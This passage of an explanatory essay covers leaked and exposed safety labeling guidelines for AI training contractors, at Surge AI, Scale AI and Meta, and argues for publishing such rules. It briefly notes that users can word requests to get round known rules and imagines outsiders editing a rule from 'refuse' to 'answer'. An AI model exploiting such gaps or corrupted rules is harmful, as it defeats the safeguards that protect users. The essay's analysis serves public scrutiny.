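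An AI grader is consistent, but that means it can repeat one misreading across millions of answers. Ambiguous requests also remain hard to judge, since Uppaal and colleagues' grader agreed least with people on those.

By 2025 and 2026, developers were using written criteria in more of their training. OpenAI's safe-completion training is one example, and in October 2025 OpenAI said it was training its models to follow the principles in its Model Spec. People often write the criteria for particular tasks. Josh Dzieza's March 2026 feature, excerpted in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, describes hundreds of contractors writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists of what made those answers ideal. Surge's specialists have written such checklists too, according to Contrary Research. A contractor who writes a checklist may have more influence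 than one who labels a single answer, because a grader can apply the checklist to every answer the model produces for that prompt.

### What contractors still do

Human rating has continued alongside this work. In September 2026 Cox reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations for Project Lily. They read the user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and rate and critique several possible answers. They are also instructed to escalate tasks with possible safety concerns. Summarizing what the user wants is very close to the guesswork that le Bonniec described, though these contractors sometimes see a whole conversation and a summary of the user's earlier activity. The extra context creates a privacy risk, since OpenAI's filter for personal details can miss some of them.

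Other OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. The work can also be very unstable. In an account excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler describes being hired and dropped on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. She wrote checklists, and on at least one platform she could discuss tasks with a reviewer by waiting in line on a 24-hour video call.

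DataAnnotation still recruits for the kind of work that "Updated Safety Guidance" governed. Its 2026 page for generalists lists rating conversations for safety and identifying potentially harmful answers, alongside checking facts and judging creative writing. Applicants qualify through a reasoning assessment of about 30 minutes, with no interview.

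## Surge AI's explanation and the second exposure

In a two-sentence statement to Inc., a Surge spokesperson said the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research," and that its examples were "intentionally provocative" because a model, like a doctor, has to know what the problem looks like. In the statement Inc. printed, Surge did not explain why the file was open.

### Testing the statement

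Surge last edited the document in July 2024, a year before Inc.'s story, so the version Blum read was not several years old. An earlier version could have been, since the company dates from 2020 and Surge told contractors what had changed since "before," which means older rules existed. Someone may also have written the rules in 2022 and only corrected a typo in 2024. But people don't usually correct documents they have abandoned, and old rules can still be in force. Surge did not say whether or when it had replaced these rules.

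The claim about internal research is harder to test, and no published passage names a client. In an undated case study about its work for Anthropic, Surge AI credited its methods to "hundreds of Surge-internal experiments." Contractors could have labeled answers for one of these experiments, which would fit both Inc.'s description of the document as guidance for contract workers and the spokesperson's reference to "our models."

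The word "purely" is doubtful because Surge's case study presented those experiments as a reason for clients to trust its data, so what it learned internally went into the work it sold. Safety rules could have gone into that work too. On Surge AI's *Stellar Data* page, an unnamed vice president at an AI startup says that Surge helped with "designing our tasks and guidelines." This shows that Surge helped at least one client write rules, but not that any client used "Updated Safety Guidance."

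Futurism's mention of Claude doesn't tie the document to Anthropic either. Futurism credited Inc. with the point, but Inc.'s article never mentions Claude.

The comparison with a doctor explains why a safety document would contain ugly prompts, since contractors need to see examples of demeaning essays to learn to recognize them. But it doesn't explain why Surge drew its lines where it did, or why it banned all medical advice.

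The most useful examples are near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, and they can be quite dull. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a request for a tobacco company's business plan. The approved answer gives the plan, while the rejected one first raises ethical questions about the business. Surge's two questions about office buildings, which aren't especially provocative, work in a similar way.

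### The files on Anthropic's work

On July 23, 2025, eight days after Inc.'s story, Business Insider reported that Surge had left more files open on Google Drive. Unlike the first set, these files named a client, Anthropic. They showed that Surge's job included making Anthropic's AI sound more human, steering it away from "offensive" remarks and improving the accuracy of its citations, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. The business relationship was already public through a Surge case study that included praise from Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan, but the working instructions had been secret.

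One spreadsheet listed the websites contractors could use. *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI* (Price, 2025) quotes Business Insider's count of over 120 permitted sites, including those of ten US universities, Bloomberg, the New England Journal of Medicine and the US National Archives. Contractors also had a list of more than 50 sites to avoid. That list included The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the publisher Wiley, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*.

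Tom's Guide guessed that Surge banned these sites over licensing or copyright, and noted that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over alleged misuse of its data. Such concerns may well explain the ban on Reddit, but not the lists as a whole, because many of the permitted sites also restrict their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar, all on the permitted list, told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their material. A copyright rule also would not obviously explain why Harvard was allowed and Stanford was excluded.

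Surge locked the files shortly after Business Insider contacted it. A spokesperson said the company takes data security seriously, documents are "restricted by project and access level where possible," and it was looking into the matter. Google Drive lets an owner restrict any file to chosen people, so the spokesperson presumably meant "where practical."

The timing looks worse for Surge than the wording. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had not known of the spreadsheet "until today," which suggests Business Insider asked about it shortly before publication. If so, Surge had about a week after Inc.'s story to look for other open files, and it missed or ignored a set about one of its best-known clients. Surge appears to have made no later public statement about either exposure, and it has announced no change in how it shares documents.

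### What a client sees of its supplier's rules

Anthropic said that its vendor had created the spreadsheet "without our involvement" and that it could not validate the contents. Surge declined to comment on this point. Anthropic's account is believable, although the company had an interest in distancing itself from a list that could attract copyright complaints, and a spokesperson may not know everything a research team has seen. The account fits the arrangement Surge advertised in its case study, which described Anthropic's researchers as needing to launch new jobs "without spending months writing long guidelines", since Surge probably wrote the guidelines if its client didn't.

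Some rules for contractors leave little trace in the data they produce, so a client that inspects only the data could miss them. Suppose one answer in 200 would normally cite The New York Times, and Anthropic checked 200 answers from contractors who were forbidden to use it. None would cite the newspaper, but a sample of 200 produced without the ban would also contain no citations of it about 37 percent of the time (0.995²⁰⁰). Anthropic could therefore infer very little from the absence.

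A client could miss a narrow rule about jokes or burglary for much longer than a total ban on medical advice, because with a ban it would see contractors rejecting one medical answer after another. A client that never asks for the guidelines may therefore train its chatbot on safety boundaries it didn't choose. It could avoid this fairly easily by requiring the supplier to deliver the guidelines, and every revision, with the labels.

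### Why labeling companies share files by link

Google's help page describes several levels of access for Drive files. Only people who have been given access can open a "Restricted" file, while anyone can find a "Public" file through a Google search. Surge's guidance was open to "Anyone with the link," which means readers need the web address but don't have to sign in. The address is too long to guess, so the file stays private only if everyone who has the address keeps it private.

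The more contractors have the link, the less likely it is that none of them will share it with an outsider. Suppose each contractor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing it, and they act independently. With n contractors, the chance that at least one shares it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10 percent for 100 contractors and 63 percent for 1,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the risk would be high even with a much smaller one if the workforce were large enough.

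Companies use links anyway because they are convenient. Google lets an owner share a file with up to 600 individual email addresses. At that limit, a project with 10,000 contractors would need 17 copies of its guidelines, and someone would have to update all of them whenever a rule changed. With a link, the company can keep one copy and paste the address into the task instructions.

A safer alternative is to manage permissions through a group, which University of Michigan's *Best Practices for Sharing in Google Drive* recommends when the list of users grows too large. Someone then has to keep the group's membership up to date, which is tedious when contractors come and go constantly. But Surge has over $1 billion in annual revenue and could presumably have done this.

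Under Google's current rules, files inherit the access settings of their folder, so one careless change to a folder's settings can expose everything inside. Viewers can also download files unless the owner prevents it, and restricting access later doesn't recover those copies.

Surge had advertised its security to clients. Surge AI (2022) announced that it had passed a SOC 2 Type I audit, in which accountants examine how a company has set up its protections for customer data. The announcement referred to data "secured in the Surge system," which may not have included guidelines on Google Drive. A Type I audit also covers a company's controls only on a particular date, so this one is weak evidence about Surge's practices in 2025.

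Surge also had a recent warning in a leak at its main competitor, Scale AI. In June 2025, Business Insider found 85 Scale AI documents, totaling thousands of pages, that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that they included at least seven confidential manuals for Google's work, which described weaknesses in its chatbot Bard. Other files listed the personal email addresses of thousands of contractors and labeled some of them as "cheating." Contractors called the system "incredibly janky."

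Outsiders could even edit some of Scale's files. If someone had changed "refuse" to "answer" in a safety rule, contractors who followed it would have produced wrong labels until somebody noticed. There is no report that this happened, or that outsiders could edit Surge's files. Scale later said it had disabled public sharing from all the systems it manages. This is a better remedy than locking files after a reporter asks about them, because it doesn't rely on each employee to choose the right setting.

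### Exposures, hacks and leaks

Tom's Guide called the Anthropic spreadsheet a "leak," a word people also use for hacks and whistleblowers' disclosures. Surge exposed its own files through a sharing setting, and readers didn't have to get past any protection. In a hack, an intruder breaks in. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the data supplier Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The attackers had targeted LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI models, and reached Mercor through it. In a whistleblower's disclosure, someone with permission to read a document decides to pass it on.

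These events call for different precautions. Tighter sharing settings would have kept strangers out of Surge's guidance, but would not have stopped a contractor from photographing the pages and would have done little against an attack like the one on Mercor. The categories can also overlap. If a contractor sent Blum the link, for example, the first exposure was partly a leak.

AI developers have made similar mistakes with their own material. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left information about an unreleased model in an unsecured data store. The magazine noted that Google had also accidentally exposed internal documentation at public web addresses.

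### Secrecy and publication

Surge handled its files badly, but it may still have had good reasons to want them private. One is that users who know the rules can word their requests to get around them. Anyone could discover the loophole in the burglary rule in two attempts, though, so publishing that rule would reveal little. There is more reason to hide finer details, such as the exact point at which an answer about weapons becomes too specific. Surge would also need to keep its hidden quizzes from contractors, or the quizzes would stop working.

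Client confidentiality is a stronger reason. Scale's open files showed competitors where Google thought Bard was weak and described at least ten of xAI's projects. A client can reasonably expect a supplier to keep such information private. Nobody has a good reason to publish the contractors' email addresses and ratings.

The best evidence for public scrutiny comes from Meta. In August 2025, Reuters obtained a leaked copy of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," over 200 pages of rules for the staff and contractors who build and train Meta's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story. Meta confirmed that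 the document was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Edward Markey then cited the rules in a letter urging Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots.

Access to such rules also lets outsiders compare how companies handle very similar requests. Meta's standards permitted a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, while Surge told contractors that a chatbot should refuse to write a demeaning essay about gay people. The public learned of these rules only because Meta's were leaked and a sharing setting exposed Surge's.

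In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found it understandable but frustrating that Meta had kept its document confidential, because such documents are "some of the best documentation out there" on how these systems can be expected to behave. Meta declined to give Reuters the updated version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

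OpenAI and Anthropic now publish some of their rules voluntarily. OpenAI argues that a public standard helps people tell whether a chatbot's odd behavior is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and says it has made many changes to the Model Spec because of public feedback. In March 2026 it also released tests that compare its models' behavior with the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers, a subject close to the one on which Meta's private rules had failed so badly. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 under a license that lets anyone reuse it, and uses the text directly in training.

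These documents contain much less detail than labeling guidelines. OpenAI acknowledges that the public Model Spec "may not include every detail," although it says the text is fully consistent with the behavior it intends. Anthropic says it wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for its general-access models and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Suppliers' rules are also missing. If Anthropic didn't know about Surge's list of websites, it could not have published the list. A developer that wants to disclose how people train its models first has to collect the instructions those people receive.

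A labeling company could publish its general rules, the reasons for them and some borderline examples, while withholding clients' names, quiz questions and the most sensitive details about weapons. Surge's explanation makes "Updated Safety Guidance" a good candidate for such publication. If the rules really are several years old, they are less useful to someone trying to get around a current chatbot, and if they were purely for internal research, Surge has no client secrets to protect. It might still want to keep its methods from competitors, but that reason is commercial and has little to do with safety.
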